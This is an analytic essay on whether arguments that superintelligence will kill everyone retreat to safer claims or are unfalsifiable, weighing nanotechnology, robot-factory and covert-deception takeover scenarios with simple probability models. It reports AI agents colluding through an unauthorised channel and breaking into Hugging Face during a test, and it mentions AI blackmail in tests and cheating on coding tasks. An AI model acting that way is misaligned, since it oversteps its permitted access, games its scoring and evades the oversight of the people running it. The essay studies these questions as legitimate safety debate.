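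Eliot's chapter contains a good example of someone who retreats from a bold claim and doesn't go back to it. Theophrastus describes a planet of unconscious machines holding "mute discussions" after humanity has gone, and insists that the argument follows from its premises. His friend Trost angrily asks whose premises they are. "Nobody really holds them," Theophrastus answers, and he compares them to walking on one's head for a show. The chapter ends there, so he never returns to his alarming story and gains nothing for his argument by disowning it.

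The same conditions apply to people who are less worried about AI. In their original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that they had the "unusual goal of stating a worldview rather than defending a proposition". *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that they defend propositions anyway. In their newsletter, Narayanan and Kapoor call their thesis "a very weak claim" and say that many readers will find it almost tautological. But they conclude from it that people needn't worry so much about how fast AI capabilities develop, even if AI systems begin to improve themselves. That is a strong conclusion, and most of Yudkowsky's argument would fail if it were true.

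I would not call this a clear motte-and-bailey, partly because Narayanan and Kapoor say a rival worldview can seem equally tautological to the people who hold it. They also make some predictions that could easily turn out to be wrong, which a writer who only wanted a safe position to retreat to would not do. For example, they predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

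### When the abstract claim is the stronger one

Whether the abstract claim is safer than the detailed one depends on which abstract claim it is, though the castle metaphor suggests that it always is. A writer who stops defending the course of events in Sable's story might fall back on the claim that some course of events after somebody builds a superintelligence leads to ruin, or on the claim that nearly every one does.

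| Claim | If one story holds up | If that route turns out to end well |
|---|---|---|
| Some route leads to ruin | The claim is proved | The claim may still be true |
| Sable's route leads to ruin | The claim is proved, if the story is Sable's | The claim is false, if the route is Sable's |
| Nearly every route leads to ruin | The claim gains a little support | The claim loses a little support, or a lot if the reason applies to other routes |

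If every route leads to ruin, then Sable's does, and if Sable's does, then some route does. So moving from Sable's route to "some route" weakens the claim, and moving to "every route" strengthens it. "Nearly every" allows a few exceptions, and Sable's route could be one of them, but it is still a far broader claim about the future than a single story.

The full Sable story also includes a prediction of which route events will take, so a writer who drops that part has made a real concession. But the writer may now be claiming more than before about how often the routes end in ruin.

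Suppose someone says a restaurant in your town is terrible. You show them a dozen good reviews, and they answer that the reviews don't matter, because nearly all the restaurants in town are terrible. They have moved to a claim that is harder to defend, since it needs much more evidence and your reviews also count slightly against it.

When Yudkowsky and Soares fall back from the virus scenario, they claim that a superintelligence would win by almost any route, which they have said all along. The ordinary version of the charge doesn't fit them, because they never retreat to a modest claim. Another version would fit if they claimed that nearly every route leads to ruin but, when asked for evidence, offered only reasons to think that some route does. A list of clever weapons that an AI might invent is evidence of that kind, because it shows that there are ways to win but leaves open how often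 an AI would get the chance to use them.

The stronger claim can still feel safer to defend because it gives a critic so little to examine. A virologist can check a claim about a virus, but nobody specializes in nearly every route to superintelligence, and a critic who refutes one route will hear that there are many others. *Immunizing Strategies and Epistemic Defense Mechanisms* (2011), a paper about pseudoscience, connects Shackel's motte-and-bailey to a wider set of ways to protect a theory from refutation. According to the paper, a skilled pseudoscientist switches between versions of a theory and may even use the ambiguity to accuse critics of misrepresenting it. But a theory can also escape refutation without any switching if no observation would count against it.

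### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this second accusation against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a stake in the answer, since they co-founded the AI company Mechanize and, as they remark at the start, their critics say their work will destroy the world. They regard Yudkowsky and Soares's book as the nearest thing to a standard case for AI doom, but complain that it has stories where it should have premises. In the chapter meant to explain why AIs will have the wrong goals, they count about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens, over 1,400 words about a fictional AI named Mink, and effectively no empirical research. Kraus makes a milder version of this complaint in Lawfare, praising the persuasive prose but saying the central thesis "remains unproven".

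A parable can be a good way to explain a premise, but it is hard to tell from the parable what the premise was. If a reader objects that real AI companies don't train anything like Mink, the writer can reply that Mink was only an illustration, and the reader then has to work out what it illustrated. The numbered argument that MIRI published separately is clearer, because a critic can reject premise 3 and everyone will know which claim is in dispute.

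Barnett and colleagues also think that the theory fits any observation. Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of bad behaviour by existing AIs as evidence of "alien drives", including blackmail in tests, cheating on programming tasks, and a chatbot that called itself MechaHitler. But they say an AI's friendly behaviour tells us little, because its developers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that one could be equally suspicious of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The coworker may be generous or may be plotting to poison everyone, but they argue that nobody should take the second explanation seriously without specific evidence of a plot.

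The comparison is less damaging than it looks, because we trust the coworker based on long experience with people, hardly any of whom poison their colleagues. We have no such record for minds produced by training, and nobody trained the coworker to hand out cookies. Still, Barnett and colleagues are right that millions of people use these systems every day in situations that never came up in training, and that very little of what they see looks like a plan to kill everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that no present system could win, so even a hostile one would have little reason to try. That may be so, but then they would expect to see little hostile behavior whether or not they are right that the systems are hostile.

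According to the essay, this is part of a long pattern. Yudkowsky and Soares did not foresee language models, or predict that AIs as capable as today's would be so easy to make friendly, and they have always said afterwards that their theory was compatible with what happened. Barnett and colleagues say it makes no difference whether the two reinterpreted their old claims or the claims were always vague, but the difference matters a lot for a charge of motte-and-bailey. Reinterpreting a claim is a shift that a critic can document by quoting what the person used to say, whereas a vague claim may never have changed.

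The most important disagreement is whether evidence from today's AIs can bear on the thesis at all. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill us, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it, on the first try. If this is correct, even a long run of well-behaved AIs gives limited reassurance. Barnett and colleagues answer that there is a wide range between powerless and all-powerful. Microsoft, for example, is hard to shut down but can't conquer the world. They expect AIs to pass through this range, and think problems will be found and fixed on the way, as engineers did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

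Yudkowsky and Soares also answer this with an analogy about people who try to enslave young dragons. Whether the dragons grew up quickly or slowly wouldn't matter much, because once they were mature they would "look at each other and nod and then roast you". Barnett and colleagues object that nobody knows whether slow growth would make dragons safer, since dragons don't exist. I think they are right that the analogy assumes, without showing, that nothing people learn from raising a young dragon still holds for an adult one. But a record of successful fixes in weak systems doesn't show that the fixes will hold in strong ones either, so both sides are extrapolating.

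### The replies

A reader reposted the essay by Barnett and colleagues on the Effective Altruism Forum, where it got a mixed reception. Some commenters rejected the demand for empirical evidence. One wrote that if an argument implies that a danger will appear only in very capable systems, it is silly to answer that nobody has observed it yet. The same commenter complained that when researchers produce the behaviour in a laboratory, people dismiss it as a toy example.

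This is a good reply to anyone who says that only experiments count, but a weaker one to Barnett and colleagues. They ask for a theory that also makes testable predictions about earlier systems, and they say explicitly that they aren't asking for a hostile superintelligence as proof. A logical argument depends on its premises, and the premises here are about how training shapes goals, which researchers can study now.

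Another commenter thought the dispute about "alien" drives was a distraction. The commenter argued that a single human with superintelligence would also be dangerous, simply because that person's preferences would differ from everyone else's. On this version of the argument, an AI would be dangerous if it pursued something other than what people collectively want, whether or not its drives were alien. The commenter wished that Barnett and colleagues had improved the argument before attacking it.

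Someone objected that this would no longer be Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and that they would probably disagree with it strongly. Replacing a weak premise with a better one is often useful, and the new argument may well be sound. But if readers then treat the original book as vindicated, they have collectively committed the motte-and-bailey Shackel describes, with one group asserting the exciting claim and another defending a related but different one.

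Another reply was about the mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training to evolution, which "trained" humans to have children and got people who like ice cream and use contraception. Barnett and colleagues say the comparison fails because evolution can change only the genome, whereas gradient descent, the usual training method, directly adjusts every connection in the network. A commenter answered that gradient descent makes those adjustments using a simple score and a simple update rule, both of which would easily fit in a genome, so developers have much less control than the number of adjustable connections suggests. This is the sort of argument the original essay says is missing, since it is about how training works, doesn't depend on a story, and is one on which an experiment could provide evidence.

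### What the thesis rules out

The thesis that everyone dies if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods is technically falsifiable, since it would be false if somebody built one that way and people survived. But the test comes too late to be of any use, because if the thesis is true, everyone will be dead by the time it is confirmed.

A useful test has to target the premises. For example, Yudkowsky and Soares think that training gives an AI drives that nobody intended. If researchers learned to read an AI's goals directly, and kept finding the goals its developers intended as AIs became more capable, that would count strongly against the premise. If they kept finding strange goals underneath friendly behaviour, that would count strongly against the view that training gives you roughly what you train for.

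Evidence also has to be able to count in both directions. Suppose that someone gives 50% to the theory of unintended drives and 50% to the theory that it's easy to make AIs nice. They think that incidents such as blackmail in tests had a 90% chance of turning up by now on the first theory and a 60% chance on the second. Seeing the incidents should raise their credence in the first theory to

0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30) = 60%.

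But if there had been no such incidents, it should have fallen to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20) = 20%.

Whatever probabilities one assigns, if the incidents support the theory, their absence would have counted against it to some degree. Yudkowsky and Soares can still give friendly conversation almost no weight, since both theories predict that a chatbot will sound the way its developers trained it to sound. But to be consistent, they would have to have counted an absence of blackmail against their own theory. Barnett and colleagues suspect that they wouldn't have, which is hard to check because the list of six incidents was compiled after they happened.

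Barnett and colleagues' alternative has a similar weakness. They say that all six behaviours are "distinctly human" and therefore support a theory of human drives. But human behaviour is so varied, from flattery to murder, that almost anything an AI does will resemble something a person has done. For the theory to rule anything out, they would have to specify which human drives AIs will have and how often AIs will act on them.

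### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, about eight months after the essay appeared, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking abilities. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, described the episode in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026). About 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from each other, communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test was scored.

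Yudkowsky and Soares could claim this as support. OpenAI had trained the agents to succeed at tasks, and they pursued success by attacking an outside company, which nobody had wanted them to do. They also worked together, as the copies of Sable do.

Barnett and colleagues could also cite the incident as support. They had written that the most plausible future risks were those with precedents in existing systems, and one of their two examples was reward hacking, in which an AI finds a way to score well without doing what its designers wanted. Breaking into a company to learn about a scoring system at least closely resembles that. The agents also weren't trying to kill anyone, and people noticed the attack. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the company traced the attack to its own agents about a week after it ended and moved to contain them.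 This fits Barnett and colleagues' picture of a period in which AIs can sometimes resist control and engineers learn from what goes wrong. That picture also requires the fixes to keep working in stronger systems, which one incident can't show.

Neither side deserves much credit for foreseeing that AIs would cheat. Under the reposted essay, a commenter describes a 1998 experiment in which researchers trained a simulated cyclist to ride towards a target. They rewarded it for approaching but forgot to punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles. The commenter argues that MIRI can't claim the discovery, since researchers knew about such behaviour before MIRI existed. The same is true of anyone who named reward hacking as a risk in 2025.

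The less familiar features of the incident were its scale, the unauthorised cooperation, and the attack on a real company outside the test. The Sable story depicts cooperating copies that break into things, but it was explicitly not offered as a prediction, so it can't be credited as one. Barnett and colleagues mention reward hacking without saying how bad it might get. The incident is evidence for whichever side would have thought it more likely beforehand, but neither the book nor the essay gives a probability. In November 2025, either side could have stated a probability that some company's agents would attack an outsider during a test before the end of 2026.

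## The nanotechnology dispute: load-bearing for which thesis?

Long before the Sable story, Yudkowsky's favourite example of how a superintelligence might kill everyone used nanotechnology, machines about the size of molecules or cells that can copy themselves. In September 2023 the blogger titotal, who played the chess games against Stockfish, looked into whether anyone could build such machines. Some readers thought his findings damaged an important part of Yudkowsky's case, while others thought he had put a lot of work into a detail. Who was right depends on which thesis is in question, because the example supports several and some need it much more than others.

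### A lower bound

*AGI Ruin* (2022) is Yudkowsky's numbered list of reasons to expect that AI will kill us. Its second point is that a sufficiently capable AI with some channel to the outside world "will not find it difficult to bootstrap to overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure". In the example that follows, an AI orders proteins from a commercial supplier and persuades an unwitting person to mix them. This produces a crude factory, which builds better machines and eventually "diamondoid bacteria". The bacteria copy themselves using sunlight and air, spread across the planet, and kill everyone within the same second.

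Yudkowsky calls this a lower bound, and says the lower bounds already worked out for nanotechnology "are sufficient to carry the point". A lower bound asserts that a superintelligence could do at least this much, so it is a reason to believe the general claim as well as an illustration of it. But "sufficient" doesn't mean "necessary". If the nanotechnology doesn't work, the point needs other support, which may or may not exist.

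The bound comes from *Nanosystems*, a book by the engineer Eric Drexler that grew out of his MIT thesis and calculates what physics would allow molecular machines to do. Samin's *Drexler's Nanosystems is now available online* (2024) reports that people in AI safety often cite the book for a lower bound on what intelligence should "probably" be able to achieve. The calculations are much less informative about how quickly someone could build such machines starting from an ordinary laboratory, and Yudkowsky's second point depends on both the physical possibility and the speed.

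The example is at least ten years older than titotal's investigation. In an earlier version, the AI goes through the same stages, but there are no bacteria, and the story stops once the AI has molecular nanotechnology, because "it doesn't really matter from our perspective what comes after that". Yudkowsky emphasizes that such an AI wouldn't have to wait for people to buy things from it, since it could rearrange matter for itself. So in this version the nanotechnology mainly serves to free the AI from the human economy.

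Some readers took nanotechnology to be replaceable even then. In *For FAI*, a discussion from about 2013 of whether it was the best example to use in public, one commenter said they had always read Yudkowsky as claiming that an AI would invent some powerful technology or use an existing one in a new way. The commenter thought there were a dozen such options, with nanotechnology "just one example". This makes it harder to dismiss that reading as a motte-and-bailey invented after the arguments about physics went badly, although a commenter's reading doesn't establish what Yudkowsky meant.

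*AGI Ruin* also uses nanotechnology for other purposes. Yudkowsky argues that somebody will have to use a powerful AI to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, and his usual example is burning all the GPUs in the world with nanomachines. He calls this example a "mild overestimate" of the power required. His list of the kinds of AI that we would have to get right on the first try includes several that can build nanotechnology, but also one that only manipulates people and another that builds something smarter than itself on hacked computers. If a critic shows that nanotechnology is very hard, the second point loses its lower bound and the argument for stopping others needs another example, but the manipulative AI is as dangerous as before.

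### What titotal found

titotal is a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations. He found no scientific literature on "diamondoid bacteria", and the earliest use of the phrase he could find was a tweet from 2021. He did find research on diamondoid mechanosynthesis, the attempt to build strong, diamond-like structures by using mechanical force to put atoms exactly where you want them. The long-term hope was a nanofactory that could make almost anything, including another nanofactory.

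The main attempt was the Nanofactory Collaboration, which Freitas and Merkle, two followers of Drexler, led from the early 2000s. They planned four stages, expected to finish the first three by 2023, and hoped for commercial nanofactories by 2030. Nearly all of their work was theoretical. One paper that titotal describes in detail simulates a tool that places two carbon atoms on a diamond surface. At this scale the tool has to bond to the atoms it carries, so they tend to come away with it when it is pulled back. titotal compares this to laying bricks with glue on your hands. In the simulations, the better version of the tool failed four times out of five. The tools would also stick to each other if they met. According to a later paper, the tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation. titotal found this "very weird and unlikely", though a commenter suggested a physical reason why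 it might be right.

Professor Moriarty of the University of Nottingham led the project's only experimental team, having joined after criticizing the idea in a debate. He told titotal that his team spent ten months on diamond and got a few poor images of the surface. Without good images, nobody can tell whether an atom has gone where it should, so the team moved to silicon, where they operated a tiny mechanical switch. As far as titotal could tell, the collaboration ended in the early 2010s without anyone having placed a carbon atom on diamond.

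titotal guessed that, at the current rate of research, nanofactories of this kind were at least 60 years away, if they were possible at all. Moriarty concluded that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon". titotal also pointed out that enthusiasts have a poor record of prediction. In 1999 Yudkowsky himself guessed that molecular nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010.

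titotal did not claim that it was impossible. He thought that self-replicating machines more impressive than bacteria could very probably exist, in some material, and he was enthusiastic about nanotechnology made from DNA. He later said that he had investigated only one method and had never claimed to debunk AI risk as a whole. His section on how far AI could speed up the research covered only the next decade or so and assumed no intelligence explosion, which is a large restriction in a reply to Yudkowsky, who was writing about a superintelligence. More tentatively, he expected that much stronger AI would run into slow experiments and deliveries of parts, and he thought people would have a very good chance of catching it if they bothered to look.

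### Whether human difficulty matters

One commenter liked the account of the research but called it "broadly non-sequiter" as a reply to Yudkowsky. The commenter argued that human scientists' struggles with this problem are little evidence of what a superintelligence could do, since it is by definition much better at solving problems. The commenter would find a physical argument more persuasive, such as one showing that the necessary reactions take more energy than such a small machine could store, because that limit would apply to any intelligence.

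This objection would be decisive if titotal had been trying to prove that a superintelligence could never build the machines. But *AGI Ruin* claims that a capable AI would not find it difficult, and being unable to rule something out is not a reason to expect it. The commenter in effect accepted this, and said the argument had never been that a superintelligence could *necessarily* build them. Someone else defended titotal's method by saying that the problems people have actually met are the only solid evidence anyone has.

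Yudkowsky's best evidence on the other side is protein folding. He recalls critics asking how even a superintelligence could predict protein shapes without planet-sized computers, and then DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted them without such computers. This is a good warning against declaring a problem too hard for AI. However, AlphaFold learned from a huge collection of protein structures already measured in laboratories, and no comparable data exists for diamond mechanosynthesis.

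The disagreement is largely about whether new experiments are necessary. A participant who runs a molecular nanotechnology company said that existing simulations are nowhere near precise enough, and that no AI could get it right without new experimental work. The first commenter was not convinced, and suggested that a superintelligence might notice patterns in existing data that people have missed, or find special cases that are easier to simulate. A third participant imagined 10,000 of the smartest human scientists and engineers, immortal and with perfect memories, who could think for a billion years but had limited computing power and could run no interesting experiments. This participant gave them about a 40% chance of succeeding and thought a superintelligence might be more capable still. That estimate is high for a group that can't run interesting experiments, but it is much less confident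 than the claim that a superintelligence "will not find it difficult".

In another exchange, a commenter told titotal that the real question was whether a million superintelligences could develop nanotechnology within a few years. The commenter's "wild guess" was 50% for some kind of very powerful nanofactory and about 5% for one made of diamondoid. titotal replied that an AI doing the research covertly would either have to work at the pace of human laboratory workers or first build an automated laboratory, which also takes people and time. The commenter thought such a laboratory might take a year or two to build, given "an obedient human nation of servants".

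But an AI with an obedient nation has already gained great power by some other means. The commenter accepted that nanotechnology might come after a takeover and had never assumed otherwise. titotal answered that nanotechnology developed that late has no bearing on whether an AI could use it to defeat humanity. He was right about that, and the exchange shows that two people can put similar probabilities on an invention and still disagree about its importance if they differ on when in the scenario it has to appear.

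### A mechanism and its role

The commenter who called the investigation a non sequitur also said that Yudkowsky "frequently says that this is not load bearing", and that this seemed obviously true, since an AI would be more likely to choose something simple, such as conventional biotechnology. Another participant disagreed, saying that nanotechnology is load-bearing for one story, in which AI kills everyone "with no warning and no signs of preparation". An AI that can quickly make its own computing hardware with tiny self-copying machines never has to build or maintain global supply chains. Otherwise it needs mines, chip factories and power stations, which people currently run. The participant added that humanity could still lose without easy nanotechnology, but would be less likely to lose in this way.

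More generally, a mechanism is distinct from the role it fills. Diamondoid bacteria are a mechanism, the particular means by which a step in the story happens. In *AGI Ruin* they have at least two roles: they kill everyone, and the technology behind them makes the AI independent of human industry. A writer can usually find another mechanism for the first role. Someone in a different discussion suggested a dormant virus that would spread before anyone noticed it. But a virus can't run a power station, so an AI that killed everyone this way would soon lose its electricity unless it had already found something else to fill the second role.

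*one does not simply replace the humans*, a reply to Yudkowsky's second point, attacks this second role. It argues that an AI that wants to survive has to replace the people who maintain its computers and the electrical grid without revealing its plan. Complex machines need long chains of mines and factories, which take time to build, so the essay predicts that an AI would do better by cooperating with people. It also raises the hope that other AIs will appear in the meantime and defend us, and claims that an AI determined to save humanity is just as likely as one determined to kill it. Nothing in the essay supports those odds. The argument about supply chains is much better, and the discovery of new ways to kill people would not refute it.

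One reply was that humans "could simply spend a while disempowered before dying". Another was that an unfriendly AI would happily cooperate with humans while checking at every step whether it still needed them. On both views, an AI may take time to become independent of humans, but humans would not be safe in the meantime.

Other mechanisms could fill the second role, and *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* proposes two. One is a mixture of engineered organisms and large machines. The other is robot factories that make more robot factories, which would require no new physics. The post cites an estimate by Carl Feynman that such factories could double about every five weeks, and concludes that they alone would be enough to replace human civilization.

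The substitutes differ a lot in speed, however. If an AI has to expand its first small factory a millionfold, it needs about 20 doublings. A commenter on the post notes that some animals double in one to three days, and at that rate the expansion would take three to nine weeks. Factories that double every five weeks would need almost two years. Another commenter guessed that a machine shop would need around five years to reproduce most of its own equipment, excluding the electronics. Twenty doublings at that rate would take a century. An AI would presumably improve on the machine shop. Real shops also buy most of what they need from the rest of the economy, but an AI that did the same would still depend on that economy. The same commenter asked why we should expect to skip the stage at which machines can copy most of themselves but still need some parts from us.

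Something else can fill nanotechnology's role only if it is quick and quiet enough for the thesis in question. Whether a thesis needs fast nanotechnology also depends on whether people still run the AI's industry after the takeover. The table shows which theses need it in each case.

| Thesis | If people still run the AI's industry | If the AI must manage without people |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover is possible | Doesn't need it | Doesn't need it, since slower factories would do |
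| Takeover comes without warning | Doesn't need it, but needs some hidden way to control people | Needs it, or something about as quick and as easy to hide |
| Takeover comes soon after superintelligence | Doesn't need it, but needs a quick way to control people | Needs it, or something nearly as quick |

The image of everyone falling over dead in the same second belongs in the right-hand column of the warning row, at least for an AI that aims to keep existing. titotal's findings count against this image because they make nanotechnology, the most familiar way of filling that role, look slower and more dependent on laboratories. The thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also belongs in the right-hand column, since it implies that nobody will be left to run anything. But it doesn't specify how much warning there will be or how long the process will take, so robot factories would be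 enough to support it.

Even a thesis that doesn't strictly require fast nanotechnology might be less certain without it. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* thought that if an AI is only slightly superhuman and has nothing better than robot factories, people might get "two or three shots at alignment" instead of one. That would weaken one of the main arguments in *AGI Ruin*, that most of the danger comes from having to succeed on the first try.

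"Without warning" also has two meanings, which the participants sometimes confused. It can mean that there is nothing to see, or that people see the preparation but don't understand it. The same commenter joked that almost anyone would notice robotic security guards, but went on to describe an AI that prepares entirely in public. It behaves beautifully, befriends everyone, and explains to investors and governments how profitable robot factories will be. We find out whether it was on our side once the factories can run without us. This scenario doesn't need nanotechnology, but it adds the substantial assumption that the AI deceives everyone for years. Until the end, the AI's behaviour would also look the same as that of a friendly one.

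### What changed afterwards

Yudkowsky answered titotal's post by saying that he had mostly stopped using the word "diamondoid" because it made people "panic" about the lack of any known way to assemble diamond, when he had meant a broader class of tightly bonded materials. He now tried to talk about "covalently bonded" bacteria, referring to the strong bonds that form when atoms share electrons. titotal thought this was worse, since all bacteria are already full of covalent bonds, and a few weeks later he wrote *why yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*. Yudkowsky replied that he had been explaining why flesh is weaker than diamond, and that a material's strength depends on its weakest links, which in proteins are much weaker than covalent bonds. He admitted that he had put one statement badly and said he would retire it. A protein engineer in the discussion thought Yudkowsky's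 comparison of proteins to spaghetti stuck together by static cling was factually wrong but a pretty good analogy.

None of this settles whether an AI could build the machines, and titotal observed that weak bonds are often useful because a machine that assembles things has to be able to let go of them. A commenter asked whether Yudkowsky could just say "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing", and titotal said he would "vastly prefer" that. The new phrase describes what the technology would do but leaves the mechanism open, so the claim is more likely to be true. It also loses some of its support, because Drexler's calculations, which justified Yudkowsky's talk of a lower bound, were about particular kinds of machine. The commenter argued that the calculations still make it plausible that a million superintelligences could work something out. Perhaps they do, but that is a judgement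 about what superintelligences could discover, which a reader can't check in a table.

Commenters also used an analogy about a sinking ship to argue over how much confidence in the scenario's ending should fall if one mechanism fails.

By 2025 Yudkowsky had given nanotechnology a smaller role. A commenter on *If Drexler Is Wrong* was pleased that he had dropped his "long-standing focus on exotic nanotech as a primary threat vector" in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That description fits the book's Sable story, where self-copying molecular machines arrive only after humanity has lost. The AI now needs about three years and a lot of human help to gain the independence that the nanofactory provided almost immediately in *AGI Ruin*.

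The book's online resources still discuss nanotechnology. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis* says that we can expect "a great deal of AI's power" to come from its ability to advance science and technology, and that scientists have sometimes predicted inventions decades or centuries before anyone built them. *Resources for Chapter 6* says that the chapter, which is about why we would lose, answers the complaint that Yudkowsky and Soares are imagining "impossible sci-fi technology" and the question of whether a superintelligence would take a long time to gain a decisive advantage. So they still use advanced technology to argue that a superintelligence would win, although the takeover in their story no longer depends on it.

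The change makes the story easier to believe, since a sceptic about molecular machines can accept nearly all of it. But it leaves Sable dependent for years on people who might notice what it is doing. Since Yudkowsky and Soares think a real AI could rise much faster than Sable, a critic who shows that Sable would get caught still has to answer the faster version, where nanotechnology's speed matters most.

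## How far a refuted detail should lower confidence in the thesis

In the comments on *diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, titotal's investigation of Yudkowsky's example, one reader remarked that an AI wouldn't need diamondoid machines because "highly engineered bacteria could do the trick". Another thought people should notice such substitutions. If the mechanism behind a claim turns out to be infeasible and another replaces it, confidence in the claim should fall at least somewhat, especially if its supporters had proposed the original mechanism many times.

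### The sinking ship

The commenter illustrated this with a passenger called Alice, who says ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert in thermodynamics and steel, explains why the boilers are fine. Alice replies that the ship will still sink, because it will hit a sandbar. She could be right, but the commenter thinks her listeners should lower their credence by some amount, particularly if she has founded a group that talks about why the ship will sink.

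Someone objected that the original theory was only that the ship would be sabotaged. On this view, a boiler explosion is one possible answer when people ask how anybody could sabotage a ship, but it was never the reason for expecting the ship to sink. Alice's inventor didn't think this objection changed much. If somebody warns of a lone saboteur, and always says "by exploding the boiler" when asked how he would do it, then learning that a lone saboteur couldn't explode the boiler is some evidence that such a saboteur is less dangerous.

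Another participant answered with a parody of *AGI Ruin*. The parody has 43 points arguing that MacGyver, the television hero who improvises with household objects, is planning to sink the ship. Point 2 gives exploding boilers as a lower bound on what he could do. Bob replies at length about the difficulties of sabotage and doubts that MacGyver's results would be as spectacular as Alice expects. The parodist says this lowers their credence in exploding boilers but doesn't "measurably" lower their credence that the ship will sink, because the explosion "isn't a load-bearing part of the argument, just a concrete example". They are right to add that this often happens in probability when agents are involved, because an agent who is blocked from using one method will try another.

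Alice's inventor had two good replies. First, suppose the people who fear MacGyver agree on ten plausible ways for him to sink the ship, chosen as the clearest, and all ten turn out not to work. It is hard to see how that could leave anyone's credence unchanged, and if ten failures should lower it, one should presumably lower it by a smaller amount. Second, suppose people who asked how MacGyver could sink the ship heard only that his superior improvisational skills are sufficient. Most people would then find him less threatening, so the examples must have been raising their credence, and taking one away should lower it.

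The thread also contains a chess version of the problem. Somebody predicts that MacGyver would win from a certain position by a particular sequence of ten moves, tries to demonstrate this by playing from that position, and loses. Whether this should change your mind depends on why you expected MacGyver to win. If his reputation was your only reason, you have mostly learned that the demonstrator is bad at chess. But if you thought the position was winning because of those ten moves, you need another reason to think so.

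When pressed on the word "measurably", the parodist said they meant it literally. If their estimate was 56.4% before Bob's reply, it would still be 56.4% afterwards, and only a change of at least 0.1 percentage points would be measurable. They asked how large an update the other side had in mind, but nobody in the exchange gave a number, so the two sides may not disagree very much. But for an estimate of 56.4% to move by less than 0.1 points, the probability of Bob's reply if the ship will sink must be within about 0.4% of its probability if the ship won't. That is believable for the Bob of the parody, who is vague about MacGyver, but would be very hard to believe for a firm refutation of the example in point 2.

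### If the mechanisms are independent

Suppose there are three known ways for MacGyver to sink the ship, and each has a 30% chance of working. There is also a 50% chance that at least one method nobody has listed would work. Suppose that all of these are independent, so that learning about one method tells you nothing about the others. More than one method might work, so the probabilities don't simply add up. It is easier to calculate the chance that everything fails. Each listed method fails with probability 0.7 and the unlisted ones all fail with probability 0.5, so the chance that MacGyver has some way to sink the ship is

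1 − 0.7³ × 0.5 ≈ 0.83.

If Bob proves that the boilers can't explode, that method's chance of failing goes from 0.7 to 1, and the result is

1 − 0.7² × 0.5 ≈ 0.76.

Refuting a second method lowers confidence in the thesis to 0.65, and refuting all three leaves only the unlisted methods, at 0.50. So Alice's inventor is right that if ten failures should lower confidence, one should lower it somewhat. But the third failure lowers it by 15 percentage points, compared with about 7 for the first, because fewer alternatives are left by then.

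The probability can't go below 0.50 in this model, however good Bob is, because he can't refute a method that nobody has mentioned. The figure for unlisted methods is therefore the most important number in the calculation, and it also has the least evidence behind it. If you raise it to 99.5%, refuting the boilers lowers the probability by less than 0.1 percentage points. One way to make sense of the parodist's position is that they are nearly certain MacGyver has the means to sink the ship, but give it only a 56.4% chance of sinking because they doubt that he wants to sink it.

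### If the mechanisms share a cause

But all the methods depend on how resourceful MacGyver is. If he is an ordinary man with a penknife, probably none will work, and if he is as resourceful as Alice believes, several probably will. Suppose there is a 50% chance that Alice is right about him, and that each method has a 60% chance of working if she is and a 5% chance if she isn't. Before Bob says anything, each method has a 32.5% chance of working, the average of the two, which is close to the 30% in the independent model.

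Then Bob refutes the boiler method. If MacGyver is capable, any given method fails with probability 0.4, so the chance that he is capable *and* the method fails is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. If he isn't capable, it fails with probability 0.95, which gives 0.5 × 0.95 = 0.475. We now know that the method fails, so the credence that he is capable is the 0.20 as a share of the two together:

0.20 / (0.20 + 0.475) ≈ 0.30.

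Every further failure multiplies by 0.4 and 0.95 again. After three, it is

(0.5 × 0.4³) / (0.5 × 0.4³ + 0.5 × 0.95³) ≈ 0.07.

It would be unfair to compare this 0.07 directly with the 0.50 from the independent model, because it is the chance that MacGyver is capable, while the 0.50 is the chance that he has some way to sink the ship. For a like-for-like comparison, suppose that he also has two unlisted methods, which work with the same probabilities as the others. (Two independent methods at 30% would give a 51% chance that at least one works, so this is about as generous as before.)

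| Methods refuted | Independent: some method works | Shared cause: MacGyver is capable | Shared cause: some method works |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 50% | 61% |
| One | 76% | 30% | 42% |
| Two | 65% | 15% | 26% |
| Three | 50% | 7% | 15% |

The gap comes mostly from how much one method's failure lowers the chances of the others. In the independent model, the sandbar still has a 30% chance after Bob rules out the boilers. With a shared cause, its chance drops from 32.5% to 21%, and after three failures the next method has only a 9% chance. Two people can therefore agree that the boilers fail, and roughly on how promising each method looked beforehand, but still disagree about how much this should lower confidence in the thesis.

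AI scenarios fall between the two models. Molecular machines, a designed virus and robot factories all need an AI that can do difficult engineering in the physical world, probably with few experiments and without people stopping it. If nanotechnology fails because nobody can skip the experiments, the other two become somewhat less likely. But an AI that gains power by manipulating people might hardly need experiments, so this failure is little evidence against that scenario.

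The result also depends on how likely the mechanism was to work for a *capable* agent. The 0.6 is high; the commenter who imagined a million superintelligences gave a diamondoid nanofactory only about 5%. At that estimate, if an incapable agent would have no chance, learning that the nanofactory can't be built lowers a 50% credence in the agent's capability only to about 49%. Yudkowsky expected much more from his example, so its failure should lower his confidence more.

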